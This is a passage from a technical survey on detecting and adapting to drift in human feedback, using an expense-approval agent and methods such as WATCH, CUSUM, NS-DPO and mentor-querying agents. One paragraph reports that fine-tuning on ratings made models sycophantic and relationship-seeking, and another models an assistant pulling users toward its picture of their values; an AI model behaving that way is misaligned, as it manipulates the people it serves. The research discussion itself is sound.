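They estimate the total by training one classifier to tell old cases from new ones using both the state and the label. A second classifier uses only the state to estimate KL_X. Subtracting the second estimate from the first gives the part due to P(y|x). At the expense desk, the total is 0.070 in world A, all from P(x), and 0.088 in world B, all from P(y|x). The two changes are similar in size, but only the change in world A shows up in the states.

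This method needs labels from both periods. Its test for a change in P(y|x) also relies on an estimate of P(y|x), so it controls false alarms only approximately.

### Monitoring the answers as they arrive

WATCH, Prinster and colleagues' method, continuously monitors for both kinds of change. It extends the conformal martingale, in which an imaginary gambler bets that new cases differ from old ones. WATCH scores each labelled case by how far the model's prediction was from the true label, so the gambler can profit when the pattern of errors changes.

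A new mix of cases can change the pattern of errors too. WATCH corrects for this by giving each old case a weight proportional to

$$w(x) = \frac{P_{\text{new}}(x)}{P_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

In world A, each old taxi fare gets a weight of 3 and every other old claim gets a weight of 0.895, so taxi fares make up 15% of the reference set's total weight. If the manager's answers still follow the old pattern, the ranks of the new errors will be spread evenly among the reweighted old ones, and the gambler will have no advantage.

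WATCH estimates the weights from the incoming states, and it starts doing so when a second gambler, who bets only on the states, has won enough money. The two gamblers' accounts together provide a diagnosis:

| Account based on states | Account based on labels | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | No change detected |
| High | Low | Mild covariate shift, for which WATCH has corrected |
| High | High | Covariate shift too extreme to correct |
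| Low | High | Change in P(y\|x) |

Prinster and colleagues created a harmless covariate shift in survey data about medical spending. The standard martingale raised an unnecessary alarm, while WATCH adapted and raised no alarm. When they introduced a harmful change in P(y|x) on the medical data, WATCH took an average of 116 labelled cases to detect it, compared with 537 for a method by Podkopaev and Ramdas that tracks errors directly. On two other data sets, the average delays were 190 against 603 and 173 against 803. Under a looser limit on false alarms, WATCH's advantage was much smaller, and on one data set the two methods were about equal.

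WATCH would diagnose world B correctly if the manager answered enough questions. The number needed depends on which claims the agent asks about. If the agent picked claims at random from all of them, the share of answers that contradicted it would rise only from 10% to 14%, because taxi claims are a small part of the total.

The diagnosis is less reliable when both kinds of change happen together. Suppose sales fall, employees claim for fewer client dinners, and the manager turns against taxis. Both accounts would grow, and the diagnosis would be extreme covariate shift by the rule in the table. An alarm from the labels can also mean that the weights were inaccurate or the manager had become careless.

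### Why labels do not settle everything

Testing for reward drift means testing whether the manager's answer is conditionally independent of the date, given the claim. If we know that P(x) has stayed the same, the test is fairly easy. Any change in the joint distribution of claims and answers must then come from P(y|x), so we can apply an ordinary two-sample test to pairs of claims and answers. The test is harder when the claims may have changed too, because a new refusal could come from a new rule or from the old rule applied to a kind of claim the manager had not seen before.

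For example, suppose the company numbers its claims in order, and the manager approves most taxi fares numbered up to 100,000 and refuses most after that. The natural explanation is that the manager changed their mind. Another possible explanation is that they always intended to refuse taxi fares numbered above 100,000, and none had come in yet. The second explanation is absurd, but it involves no change in P(y|x), and no number of ordinary answers can rule it out. In principle, a less conspicuous detail, such as the pence in the total, could play the same role as the claim number.

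Hinder and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Shah and Peters. With continuous data, if a test keeps its false-alarm rate below 5% for every distribution in which the answer doesn't depend on the date, its chance of detecting any particular dependence is also at most 5%. A useful test therefore has to assume something about the data. We might assume that the manager doesn't care about claim numbers, or treats two nearly identical fares alike. Repeating cases requires fewer assumptions, because the manager judges exactly the same claim on both dates, but the results apply only to the claims that someone chose to repeat.

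Many detectors avoid a direct test and watch the model's error rate. Hinder and colleagues prove that this can fail in two ways when the model has limited flexibility. Imagine a model that can only approve everything or refuse everything:

- Taxis and train tickets each make up 5% of claims. The manager has been refusing train tickets, then starts to accept them and refuses taxis instead. "Approve everything" is still the model's best rule and its error rate is unchanged, so the detector misses the drift.
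- The manager has always refused taxis, and their share rises from 5% to 15%. The error rate of "approve everything" goes up, so the detector raises an alarm even though the manager still wants the same things.

More flexible models have the same problem on larger sets of cases. Hinder and colleagues measure flexibility by the VC dimension d, the largest number of cases that a class of models can label in every possible way. They show that on any set of more than 4(d + 1) cases, a change in P(y|x) can leave both the best model and its error rate the same. Such changes may be rare in practice. In world B, for instance, the expense agent's error rate would clearly rise if the manager answered a question about every claim.

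Hinder and colleagues also tested detectors on streams of 1,500 cases. Each stream contained one change in P(y|x), which came together with a change in P(x), and several changes in P(x) alone. They scored the detectors by F1 on how well they picked out the change in P(y|x). A detector that raised the alarm in every scoring period would get 0.15, and one that perfectly detected every change in P(x) would get 0.33. These are average scores over 200 runs for some of the combinations they tried:

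| Detector | Electricity | Forest | RBF | SEA | STAGGER | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KSWIN, single model | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| HDDM, ensemble | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| DDM, ensemble | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| ADWIN, ensemble | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| ShapeDD, no labels | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.41 |

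The methods in the first four rows use the model's errors. Their scores are mostly poor, except on STAGGER, a very simple artificial stream. False alarms are a large part of the reason. On four of the six streams, DDM raised more than five alarms on average in the seven periods when nothing had changed.

ShapeDD beat many of the detectors that used labels, though it could respond only to the change in P(x) that came with the change in P(y|x). Its scores are not far from 0.33, the score a perfect detector of changes in P(x) would get.

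Hinder and colleagues suggest using an unsupervised detector to find possible change points, then testing P(y|x) at each one. In world B, the detector would find no change points unless it had the manager's answers as well as the claims.

### Learning from answers that disagree

When new answers contradict old ones, the agent has to decide how much weight to give each. Standard training on human preferences gives them equal weight and so treats the contradiction as noise. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, discount the older answers instead. They start from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes a language model on pairs of responses where a person preferred one to the other. Their version, NS-DPO, multiplies the loss on each pair by

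$$\gamma^{\,T - t - 1}$$

where t is when the person gave the answer, T is the present, and γ is a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose the manager answers the same number of taxi questions every day and γ is 0.95 per day. Answers given after day 100 outweigh the earlier ones within 14 days, compared with 100 days under equal weights. The drawback is that old answers lose weight even when the manager hasn't changed, so the full history never counts for more than 20 days of fresh answers.

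Discounting old answers also can't replace getting new ones. If the manager answered 25 questions about taxis in the first week and none since, all 25 answers lose nearly the same proportion of their weight, so the majority answer is still that taxis are fine.

In tests with language models, NS-DPO predicted current preferences up to about 20 percentage points better than standard methods after a sudden change, and did as well as DPO when nothing had changed. But Son and colleagues created the drift artificially, by switching between automated reward models or gradually blending survey opinions from one country into those from another. Their tests therefore show that discounting helps when preferences drift, not how often preferences drift.

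Son and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the regret when preferences drift, which shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4) for n answers. Standard methods achieve n^(−1/2) when preferences are fixed. Halving the limit therefore takes 16 times as many answers under drift, instead of four times.

### Which changes should an agent follow?

Even if we knew that someone's answers had changed permanently, we would still have to decide whether the agent should follow the new ones. Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate changes, such as a view revised after reflection, from arbitrary ones, such as the effects of tiredness. Many of their participants relied more heavily on a single feature as the sessions went on. They may have been tired and taken a short cut, in which case their earlier answers are the better guide, or they may have worked out what mattered most to them, in which case the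 later answers are better. The choices would look the same either way, so Keswani and colleagues recommend also asking people for their reasons.

NS-DPO gives the most weight to the latest preferences. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew would instead take a weighted combination of the values of a person's past, present and expected future selves. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) discusses this proposal alongside L. A. Paul's argument that some experiences transform a person. An assistant that holds people to their current values might keep them from having such experiences.

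Tomašev and colleagues are mainly worried about "value lock-in", and they model it mathematically. In each step, the assistant's picture of the user's values moves a fraction λ of the way towards the user's actual values. The assistant also pulls the user back towards that picture with strength α, while the user adapts to changing circumstances at rate w. If the values that best suit the circumstances move at a steady speed v, and we ignore the influence of other people, these rules imply that the user lags behind by

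$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

Without the assistant's pull, the lag would be v/w. It doubles if the pull is as strong as the assistant's learning rate. This simplified model assumes that there is a best set of values for the circumstances, but it shows how an assistant that learns slowly could hold its user back.

An agent that follows every change in people's judgments risks following changes it helped cause. If talking to an AI about feelings makes people more likely to choose an AI again, the AI has partly caused their new preference. Kirk and colleagues found that fine-tuning on people's ratings made models more sycophantic and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. People rewarded both traits in the short term, though the long-term effects may be harmful.

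At the expense desk, the manager has the authority to set the rule, so the agent should follow a real change of mind. But one unexpected refusal may be a slip, so the agent shouldn't reverse the rule because of it. Instead, it could show the manager both answers and ask which one stands, much as Keswani and colleagues suggest pointing out people's inconsistent answers to them. If the manager has changed their mind, the agent gets an explicit new rule, and if the refusal was a slip, it has only asked one extra question.

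## What goes wrong when an agent asks only about cases that look new or uncertain?

If the expense agent asks only about claims that look new or uncertain, it may never get a second answer about taxi fares, because on day 100 they look like neither. Until it has two conflicting answers, it can't ask which one applies.

Designers have good reasons to want an agent that asks only about unfamiliar cases. Its questions can keep it out of dangers it knows nothing about, and under certain assumptions it can provably manage with fewer and fewer of them.

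### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) studies agents that can make mistakes they can't undo. Most learning algorithms with performance guarantees try every kind of behaviour and make up for the bad results later, but a self-driving car can't make up for a crash. In the simplest version of the problem, one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever. An agent with no prior knowledge can't tell which is which, so it needs outside help.

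The help comes from a mentor, who shows the agent what they would do in the current state. The agent never observes a reward. It keeps a store of the unfamiliar states it has asked about, with the mentor's answers, and it separately keeps a weight for each of a set of candidate policies. At each of T steps it does the following:

1. Pick a provisional action at random, with probabilities that match the total weight of the candidates favouring each action.
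2. Search the store for the nearest state in which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If that state is farther away than a threshold ε, ask the mentor, do what they say, and add the state and the answer to the store.
4. Otherwise, take the provisional action.
5. Whatever happened in steps 2 to 4, ask the mentor with probability k/T and use the answer to update the weights.

The search in step 2 makes this stricter than an ordinary novelty detector. If the agent is about to refuse a taxi fare, it needs a similar claim that the manager refused, and the 25 fares it has seen the manager approve don't count.

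The rule relies on an assumption called local generalization, which says that what the mentor does in one state is nearly as good in a similar one:

$$\left| \mu_t(s, \pi^m(s)) - \mu_t(s, \pi^m(s')) \right| \le L\, \lVert s - s' \rVert$$

Here π^m(s) is the mentor's action in state s, and μ_t(s, a) is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe at time t if the agent takes action a in state s. The constant L limits how quickly advice becomes less reliable as the distance between states grows. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry a similar risk of cancer, so advice about one should apply to the other.

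The proof starts by counting mistakes. Suppose the weighted candidates disagree with the mentor on R occasions on average. When a disagreement gets past step 3, the mentor must have chosen the same action in some state within ε, so the mistake costs at most Lε. The total cost is therefore at most LεR. A smaller ε makes each mistake cheaper, but the agent then needs more questions to cover the state space, in proportion to 1/εⁿ if states have n dimensions. Plaut and colleagues balance the two with

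$$\varepsilon = T^{-1/(n+1)}, \qquad k = T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$$

With these choices, the expected loss from catastrophes over the whole run shrinks towards zero as T grows.

The agent also has to earn reward, so the proof splits its regret in two. One part comes from ending up in worse states than the mentor would have reached, and the other from choosing worse actions in the states it does reach. Any agent that reliably avoids catastrophes keeps the first part small, because a bad move to another state can itself count as a catastrophe. The final bounds, up to constant factors, are

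$$\text{regret} \lesssim L\,T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\left(d \ln T + \tfrac{1}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \text{queries} \lesssim T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\left(d + \tfrac{1}{\sigma} + \mathbb{E}[D^n]\right)$$

where d is the VC dimension of the candidate policies, D is the largest distance between any two states the agent visits, and σ is smaller when the next state can be concentrated on fewer possibilities. Regret here means the shortfall compared with the mentor, who doesn't have to be optimal. Since the exponent is below 1, both the average regret per step and the share of steps with a question go to zero. Plaut and colleagues believe this may be the first proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown environment where some errors are permanent.

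They also say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of the distance between states, and the bounds are barely below T when n is large. With a million claims, the agent asks at random about one in ten if there are two dimensions, and more than half if there are ten.

### The mentor who never changes

In the model, the chance of avoiding catastrophe, μ_t, may vary over time, but the mentor's policy, π^m, is fixed. An adversary chooses the policy at the start, and from then on the mentor reports what it prescribes. The reward function is also fixed in the final theorem, where the agent maximizes reward.

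This makes the first kind of variation less threatening than it sounds. If taxi fares became harmful but the manager kept approving them, the agent would keep approving them too and have no regret, because its regret is measured against the manager.

World B changes the manager's answers. Take a fare on day 130 that is identical to one the manager approved in the first week, so that s = s′. If we put the reward in place of μ, refusing the fare now earns 1, while following the stored answer earns 0. Local generalization would then require

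$$|1 - 0| \le L \times 0$$

which is false for every L. The agent provisionally approves the fare, finds an approved fare at distance zero, and pays without asking. It never deletes anything from the store, so taxi fares that it means to approve will count as familiar for as long as it runs.

The proof also relies on a fixed mentor when it bounds R, which grows only logarithmically with the number of answers because one of the candidate policies always agrees with the mentor. Once the manager has changed their mind, no policy that looks only at the claim can agree with all of their answers. Bounds for that harder problem typically grow like √T, which Plaut and colleagues note is too weak for the final step of their proof.

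The theorem's guarantee still holds for the problem it addresses, which is how to act safely in an unknown and dangerous environment with a mentor whose judgment can be trusted throughout.

Adding the date to the state would partly repair the rule. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 claims a day for 1,000 days, and we scale the date to run from 0 to 1. With three dimensions, ε is about 0.032, or 32 days. The agent would ask about an otherwise familiar taxi fare roughly every 32 days and would hear the manager's first refusal around day 127. Because that refusal doesn't match its provisional approvals, it would then ask about every taxi fare until its weights changed. This would take many questions but would stop the wrong payments. The guarantee would still fail, because two similar claims on either side of the change would be very close together and get opposite answers. L would have to be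 so large that the bound on regret exceeded the total number of claims.

### What the random questions reveal

The original rule, without the date, gives the agent another chance to notice the change through the random audits in step 5, when it asks about cases picked by chance, whatever it thinks of them. With two dimensions and a million claims, the agent audits about 100 claims a day, of which five are taxi fares. On day 100 the manager will refuse nearly all of those five. Two refusals earlier raised the probability of a change from 5% to 81%, so the agent will have strong evidence by the end of the day.

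But Plaut and colleagues' example learner can't treat this as evidence of a change. It multiplies a candidate's weight by 1/e, or about 0.37, each time the candidate disagrees with the mentor. If two candidates differ only on taxis, then by the end of day 99 the one that refuses taxis has made about 495 errors and the other has made none, because Plaut and colleagues' mentor makes no slips. The candidates' weights then differ by a factor of e⁴⁹⁵. From day 100, the refusing candidate gains on the other by a factor of e⁵ a day, so it takes 99 days to draw level.

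The agent wrongly pays about 4,950 fares during those 99 days. The manager's usual 10% of slips would slow learning before the change and unlearning after it by the same proportion, so the agent would still switch at around the same date.

An agent like this takes as long to drop a rule as the rule was in force. If the manager changes their mind halfway through the 1,000 days, the agent wrongly pays taxi fares until the end, about 25,000 of them, or 2.5% of all claims. The share would be the same over a longer horizon T with a change at its midpoint, so regret would grow in proportion to T.

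Once the weights have changed enough, the agent begins to propose refusing taxi fares. Its store contains no refused taxi fare, so it asks the manager, who confirms the refusal, and the agent stores it. The store then contains both answers for taxis, and the novelty check lets either one through. If the manager later decided to allow taxis again, the check would again flag nothing.

The random answers would be much more useful to a learner that gives old answers less weight, as NS-DPO does. A designer could use such a learner in the first step of Plaut and colleagues' construction, but the rest of the proof wouldn't cover it. The audit rate also falls as the horizon gets longer. It is about 3% for a billion claims in two dimensions, and whether that is enough depends on how soon the company needs to notice a change.

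### Confident mistakes

Some agents ask when they are uncertain, whether or not the case looks new. They do no better in world B if their models assume a fixed reward.

Suppose the agent asks about taxi fares until the standard deviation of its estimated approval rate falls below 5 percentage points. At a 90% approval rate, this takes answers on about 40 fares, fewer than the agent handles in a day. After that, the estimate and its standard deviation can't change until the agent gets more answers.

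More answers don't necessarily fix this. Suppose the agent also receives five random answers about taxis a day, as in the previous example, and gives old and new answers equal weight. By the end of day 129 it has 495 answers from before the change and 150 from after it. Its estimate is about 71%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so the true rate of 10% is more than 30 standard deviations away. That standard deviation would be correct for 645 answers if the manager's approval rate had been constant. It is too small here because the agent's model doesn't include the possibility that the rate has changed.

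A similar problem arises in active learning, the study of how to choose which cases to label, when data arrive as a stream. The usual strategy, uncertainty sampling, requests labels for the cases where the model's predictions are least certain. Zliobaite, Bifet and colleagues (2011) point out in *Active Learning with Evolving Streaming Data* that these cases tend to lie near the decision boundary, where the model switches from one answer to the other. If a change happens elsewhere, the model gets no labels from the affected region and fails to adapt.

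Uncertainty sampling can catch reward drift near the boundary. Suppose the manager has been approving client dinners up to £60 a head, and the agent asks about those between £55 and £65. If the manager lowers the limit to £50, the agent will soon see refusals for dinners at £57. But it won't learn that the manager has turned against taxis, because it has always approved those with confidence and so doesn't ask about them. In both cases, the reward changes while the claims stay the same.

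Zliobaite and colleagues address this by combining uncertainty with some randomness, so that requests aren't confined to the boundary, and by controlling how the labelling effort is spread over time. They developed two such strategies in 2011 and three in a longer paper, *Active learning with drifting streaming data* (2014). In their experiments, the strategies reacted well to changes that could occur anywhere among the inputs and at unexpected times.

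If the threshold for asking is partly random, confidence makes an agent ask less often but can't stop it from asking altogether. Suppose the expense agent asks whenever its confidence in an answer is below 70%. It is 89% confident about taxi fares, so it never asks about them. If it instead multiplies the threshold for each claim by a new random number from a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2, the threshold will exceed 89% for about 9% of claims, which means four or five questions about taxis a day. Even if the agent were completely certain about taxis, it would still ask about 1.6% of them, or nearly one a day.

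### Agents that stop asking

Krueger and colleagues showed that when payoffs are fixed, the best strategy is to query for a while and then stop for good. Computing the best moment to stop is impractical except in small problems, so they propose a rule of thumb, the mind-changing cost heuristic. At each step the agent estimates m, the number of queries in a row that it would take to change its mind about which option is best. With two options, the estimate is

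$$m = 2\,\big((n+1)\,\Delta\big)^2$$

rounded up, where n is the number of times it has observed the worse option's reward and Δ is the estimated difference between the two average rewards. The agent pays for another query only if

$$c\,m < \alpha \times (\text{expected regret from committing now})$$

where c is the cost of a query and α is a setting that makes the agent more or less willing to ask.

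Suppose approving taxi fares appears to earn 0.8 more than refusing them. After 12 observations of refusals, the agent estimates that it would take 217 queries to change its mind, and after 24 observations it estimates 800. The expected regret from committing falls as the agent becomes more confident that it has the right answer. At some point the inequality fails, and the agent commits to approving taxis for the remaining steps. This saves money if payoffs are fixed. In world B, the same estimate of 800 queries gives the agent a reason not to ask a question whose answer would now surprise it.

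Krueger and colleagues also tested an agent that queries with probability 1/t at step t. This agent never stops altogether, which sounds safer. But the chance that it asks nothing between steps 5,001 and 10,000 is

$$\frac{5000}{5001} \times \frac{5001}{5002} \times \cdots \times \frac{9999}{10000} = \frac{1}{2}$$

If the reward changed halfway through a 10,000-step run, the agent would have an even chance of asking no further questions. The same is true for any run length, so waiting longer doesn't help.

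The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) reduces its contact with mentors in a similar way, but it avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on them for its rewards. Its prior allows rewards as low as −L, a large negative number, although the true rewards all lie between 0 and 1. After long experience of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from anything unprecedented and, as far as it can tell, a lot to lose.

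This agent hands control to a mentor in two situations:

- Its predicted future reward falls to −1 or below. The expected number of steps on which this happens has a fixed upper limit, even if the agent runs forever.
- A random trigger fires, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t. That is one in ten at step 1,000, one in a hundred at step one million, and one in a thousand at step one billion. Each of these handovers lasts for several steps, and the length grows slowly with t.

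The mentors explore for about T^(2/3) log T of the first T steps, a share that approaches zero as T grows. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent nevertheless eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost all times. They also prove that if L is large enough, the agent never causes a given kind of simple event before a mentor has.

In world B, rare contact with mentors does no harm, because this agent sees a reward after every action and so should notice the change. On day 100 it would pay 50 taxi fares and receive a reward of zero each time. The theory also covers such a change, because it allows the environment to depend on the whole history. One of the environments that the agent considers from the start is therefore "taxis earn a reward until day 100 and nothing afterwards".

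The expense agent isn't in this position, because its only evidence about rewards comes from the manager. If we hid the rewards from Ebtekar and Cohen's agent, the random handovers wouldn't make up for the loss, because the agent learns from the observations and rewards that follow each action and not from which action the mentor chose. A manager who took over for one claim and refused a taxi fare would get that claim right, but the agent would then go back to paying the others.

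### Asking for labels only after an alarm

Some detectors use two stages to reduce the feedback they need. The first stage monitors the inputs without labels, and if it raises an alarm, the second requests labels to check whether the alarm was justified. MD3, the margin-density method, works this way. *Request-and-Reverify* (Yu, Wang and Príncipe, 2018) develops the idea further and explains the trade-off. The second stage can dismiss false alarms but cannot detect a change that the first stage missed, so the two together miss at least as many changes as the first stage alone.

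One of their two methods, HHT-CU, tracks a classifier's average uncertainty in the first stage. The other, HHT-AG, applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each feature. Yu and colleagues tested both on eight artificial streams, each with four sudden changes. The table shows three of them, with scores for how reliably each detector found the changes (1 is best). DDM and HDDM monitor the classifier's errors, so they need the label of every case.

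| Stream | Labels requested by HHT-CU | HHT-CU | DDM | HDDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2CDT | 29% | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| 4CRE-V1 | 29% | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| 4CR | 0% | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

On the first two streams, HHT-CU did better than DDM with less than a third of the labels. On 4CR, the distribution of the inputs stays the same and only the labelling rule changes. Both HHT-CU and HHT-AG raised no alarm, requested no labels and missed the change. Yu and colleagues conclude that reliable detection in such cases requires enough true labels.

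The results on USENET1, a stream of newsgroup messages in which a user's interests change, are more mixed. HHT-AG again found no changes and requested no labels, and the classifier's accuracy was 57%, the same as without updates. HHT-CU found every change using 31% of the labels and reached 85% accuracy. HHT-CU's first stage uses only the messages and the classifier's outputs on them, so the mix of messages had presumably changed along with the user's interests, in a way that tests of single features didn't detect.

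At the expense desk in world B, the first stage can raise only false alarms, and the second stage can miss the change even when a false alarm prompts it to request labels. When HHT-CU raises an alarm, it requests labels for the cases just before and just after the alarm, then tests whether the relationship between inputs and labels differs between the two groups. Suppose a false alarm happens on day 130 and the groups cover a day or two on either side. All the claims then come from after the change, so the manager refuses taxis in both groups, the test finds no difference, and the method dismisses the alarm.

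Even if the first stage raises an alarm on the right day, the second stage could miss reward drift. Suppose sales fall on day 100, dinner claims drop, and the first stage correctly detects a shift. The second stage then requests labels for claims from both sides of day 100. These labels are the manager's current judgments, so on day 101 the manager will judge last week's taxi fares by this week's rule. They refuse both the old fares and the new ones, and the test again finds no difference. The timing of the request wouldn't matter if the label were a fact about the case, such as whether a borrower defaulted. To detect reward drift, the second stage would have to compare the new answers with answers the manager gave before the change, or with the predictions of a model trained on those earlier answers.

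### Novelty detection under covariate shift

Asking about unfamiliar cases should work best when the cases change and the reward doesn't. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) tests it under these conditions with a benchmark called YRC-Bench (YRC stands for "yield and request control"). An AI agent, the novice, has mastered a set of training tasks. It then faces test tasks with different starting states or dynamics but the same reward function, and at each step it either acts or hands control to an expert. The 19 environments include grid mazes, video games and tasks for a simulated robot arm.

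The novice trains without access to the expert, so its threshold for asking for help has to be set in advance. Danesh and colleagues choose the threshold by simulating the test. They train a deliberately weak novice on fewer tasks, use the ordinary novice as its expert, and keep the threshold that works best for this pair. The final score is the reward minus a penalty for each step the expert controls, combined over a range of penalties.

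They compared several ways to decide when to ask:

- A novelty detector, Deep SVDD, trains a neural network to map familiar states into a small sphere and flags states that land far from its centre.
- Logit-based methods use the novice's confidence in its own choice of action, such as the gap between the probabilities of its two favourite actions.
- A random method hands over control with a fixed probability at every step.

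The logit-based methods did significantly better than the novelty detector in 10 of the 19 environments. No method was best in more than three environments, and the random method beat more sophisticated ones in several. In 10 environments, a policy that learned when to ask by practising with the real expert on the test tasks did substantially better than the simple thresholds.

The novelty detector probably did poorly because the novice can handle some unfamiliar states well. A maze with new colours may be just as easy despite looking very strange, and a small change in how an obstacle moves may be fatal even though nothing looks unusual. Danesh and colleagues conclude that simple confidence measures often suffice when a shift mainly affects the agent's behaviour rather than the appearance of its environment.

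This result comes from one detector with default settings, so it shouldn't count heavily against novelty detection in general. Danesh and colleagues also describe an implementation in which the agent hands over control when the anomaly score is *below* the threshold, which is the opposite of the rule in their main text. If the code did this, the agent asked about the most familiar states, and the comparison understates what the detector can do.

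*YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the published version of this work, describes the desired ability as recognising when the agent is likely to fail in a novel situation. In world B, however, the agent fails in a situation it has met thousands of times. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a newer benchmark, similarly focuses on coping with faulty sensors, disturbances and slow shifts in the environment, all of which can alter what an agent observes. To test for reward drift, a benchmark would have to change the expert's answers in states that the novice already handles confidently, and leave everything else unchanged.

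## How many questions does it take to notice a reward change?

To notice that the manager has turned against taxis, the expense agent needs answers about fares it believes it already understands. How many it needs depends on how noisy the answers are and how many false alarms the company can tolerate. How many days this takes also depends on how often the agent asks.

### Adding up the evidence

The standard method is the cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It keeps a running total of the evidence for a change. After the nth answer the total is

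$$S_n = \max\left(0,\; S_{n-1} + \ln\frac{P_{\text{after}}(y_n)}{P_{\text{before}}(y_n)}\right)$$

and the alarm sounds when the total reaches a threshold b.

A refused taxi fare is nine times as likely after the change as before it (90% against 10%), so each refusal adds ln 9, or about 2.2, to the total. Each approval subtracts the same amount. The total can't fall below zero, so later refusals don't have to cancel out a long run of approvals. In Plaut and colleagues' example they did have to, so the learner needed 99 days to unlearn 99 days of approvals.

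As *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains, the log-likelihood ratio is negative on average before the change and positive on average after it, when its mean equals the KL divergence between the new and old answers. For taxis this is 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2, or about 1.76 nats per answer. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.) The number of answers needed is therefore roughly

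$$\frac{b}{\text{KL}}$$

The average number of answers between false alarms grows like e^b, according to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022). With b = ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9, the agent needs 6.9/1.76 ≈ 4 taxi answers to notice the reward change.

CUSUM achieves the smallest possible worst-case average delay for a given false-alarm rate, a result by Moustakides that *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) recounts. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) gives the intuition for why the delay can't be much shorter. To limit false alarms to one per γ observations, a detector has to collect ln γ nats of evidence, and each observation supplies only the KL divergence on average.

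Now suppose the agent audits 1% of all claims at random. That is ten claims a day, including one taxi fare every two days. Getting four answers about taxi fares takes about eight days, and the agent wrongly approves about 400 fares in that time. An agent that asks only about claims that look new gets no answers about taxi fares, so its total stays at zero and it never raises an alarm.

These figures are approximate because the total moves in steps of 2.2. Three more refusals than approvals bring it to 6.6, just short of the threshold, so the alarm goes off only when the difference reaches four. The exact average delay is 4.8 answers, or nearly ten days, with a false alarm about once in 9,200 taxi answers. Lowering the threshold to 6.5 cuts the average delay to 3.6 answers, or about a week, but raises the false alarm rate to about once in 1,000.

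The agent also needs a separate total for each category. If it pooled all its audits, the share of answers that contradict it would rise only from 10% to 14%. Each answer would carry 0.008 nats, and the alarm would take about 860 answers, or 86 days. But with separate totals, every category can produce false alarms. At ten audits a day, the desk would have a false alarm about every 100 days with a threshold of 6.5, or about every two and a half years with a threshold of 6.9.

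Noise makes a large difference. The participants in the kidney experiment departed from their usual answers 6% to 20% of the time, a range that covers the first three rows here:

| Slips | Nats per answer | Taxi answers needed | Days | Fares wrongly approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 2.42 | 2.9 | 6 | 290 |
| 10% | 1.76 | 3.9 | 8 | 390 |
| 20% | 0.83 | 8.3 | 17 | 830 |
| 30% | 0.34 | 20.4 | 41 | 2,040 |

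So far, the designer has known how the manager would answer after a change. *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Sampling Control* (Hou, Bidkhori and Banerjee, 2024) assumes only that the new distribution belongs to a known family, and builds the detector for the least favourable member. If the manager might approve anything from 10% to 50% of taxi fares after a change, the designer would build for 50%. The detector would then need about five answers to detect a complete reversal, instead of four, and about 14 to detect a drop to 50%. A detector built for a complete reversal would need about 20 to detect the drop to 50%.

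### Asking again because time has passed

CUSUM processes answers but doesn't determine when to ask for them. An agent has no reason to ask about taxis again unless it believes the manager's rule can change. If it does, it has a reason to ask even if taxis look the same as before.

Suppose there is a chance h each day that the manager drops the rule. If the manager's answers contain no slips, then n days after the last answer the chance that the rule has changed is

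$$1 - (1-h)^n$$

If the reward changes with probability h = 0.005 per day, or once every 200 days on average, the probability that it has changed at least once is 3% after six days, 14% after 30 and 39% after 100.

How long should the agent wait? Let c be the cost of a question, L the loss per day from an unnoticed change, and τ the number of days between questions. Asking costs c/τ per day. A change is equally likely to come at any point between two questions, so it goes unnoticed for τ/2 days on average and costs Lτ/2. Changes come at a rate of h per day, so the total daily cost is

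$$\frac{c}{\tau} + \frac{hL\tau}{2}, \qquad\text{which is smallest at}\qquad \tau = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{hL}}$$

In world B the agent makes 50 mistakes a day, so L is 50. If asking a question is as bad as making five mistakes, the best interval between questions is √(10/0.25), or about 6.3 days. The combined loss from questions and mistakes then averages the equivalent of about 1.6 mistakes a day, compared with 5.1 for asking daily and 3.9 for asking every 30 days.

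At that point the agent is still 97% sure that the manager approves of taxis. It asks anyway because a wrong belief would cause 50 mistakes a day. A rule such as "ask when confidence falls below 70%" works badly here because confidence would take 71 days to fall that far at this hazard rate.

The designer will rarely know h precisely, but a rough estimate works fairly well. If the true rate is four times the designer's guess, the agent waits twice as long as it should, which raises the overall loss by only 25%.

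The formula assumes that changes are rare compared with the interval and that one answer is enough to tell whether the reward has changed. With 10% slips, one refusal isn't enough. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection with On-Off Observation Control* (2011) handles noisy observations with two thresholds on the probability of a change. Below the lower threshold, the agent doesn't ask, but the probability still rises because of the hazard rate. Between the thresholds it keeps asking, and above the upper threshold it declares a change.

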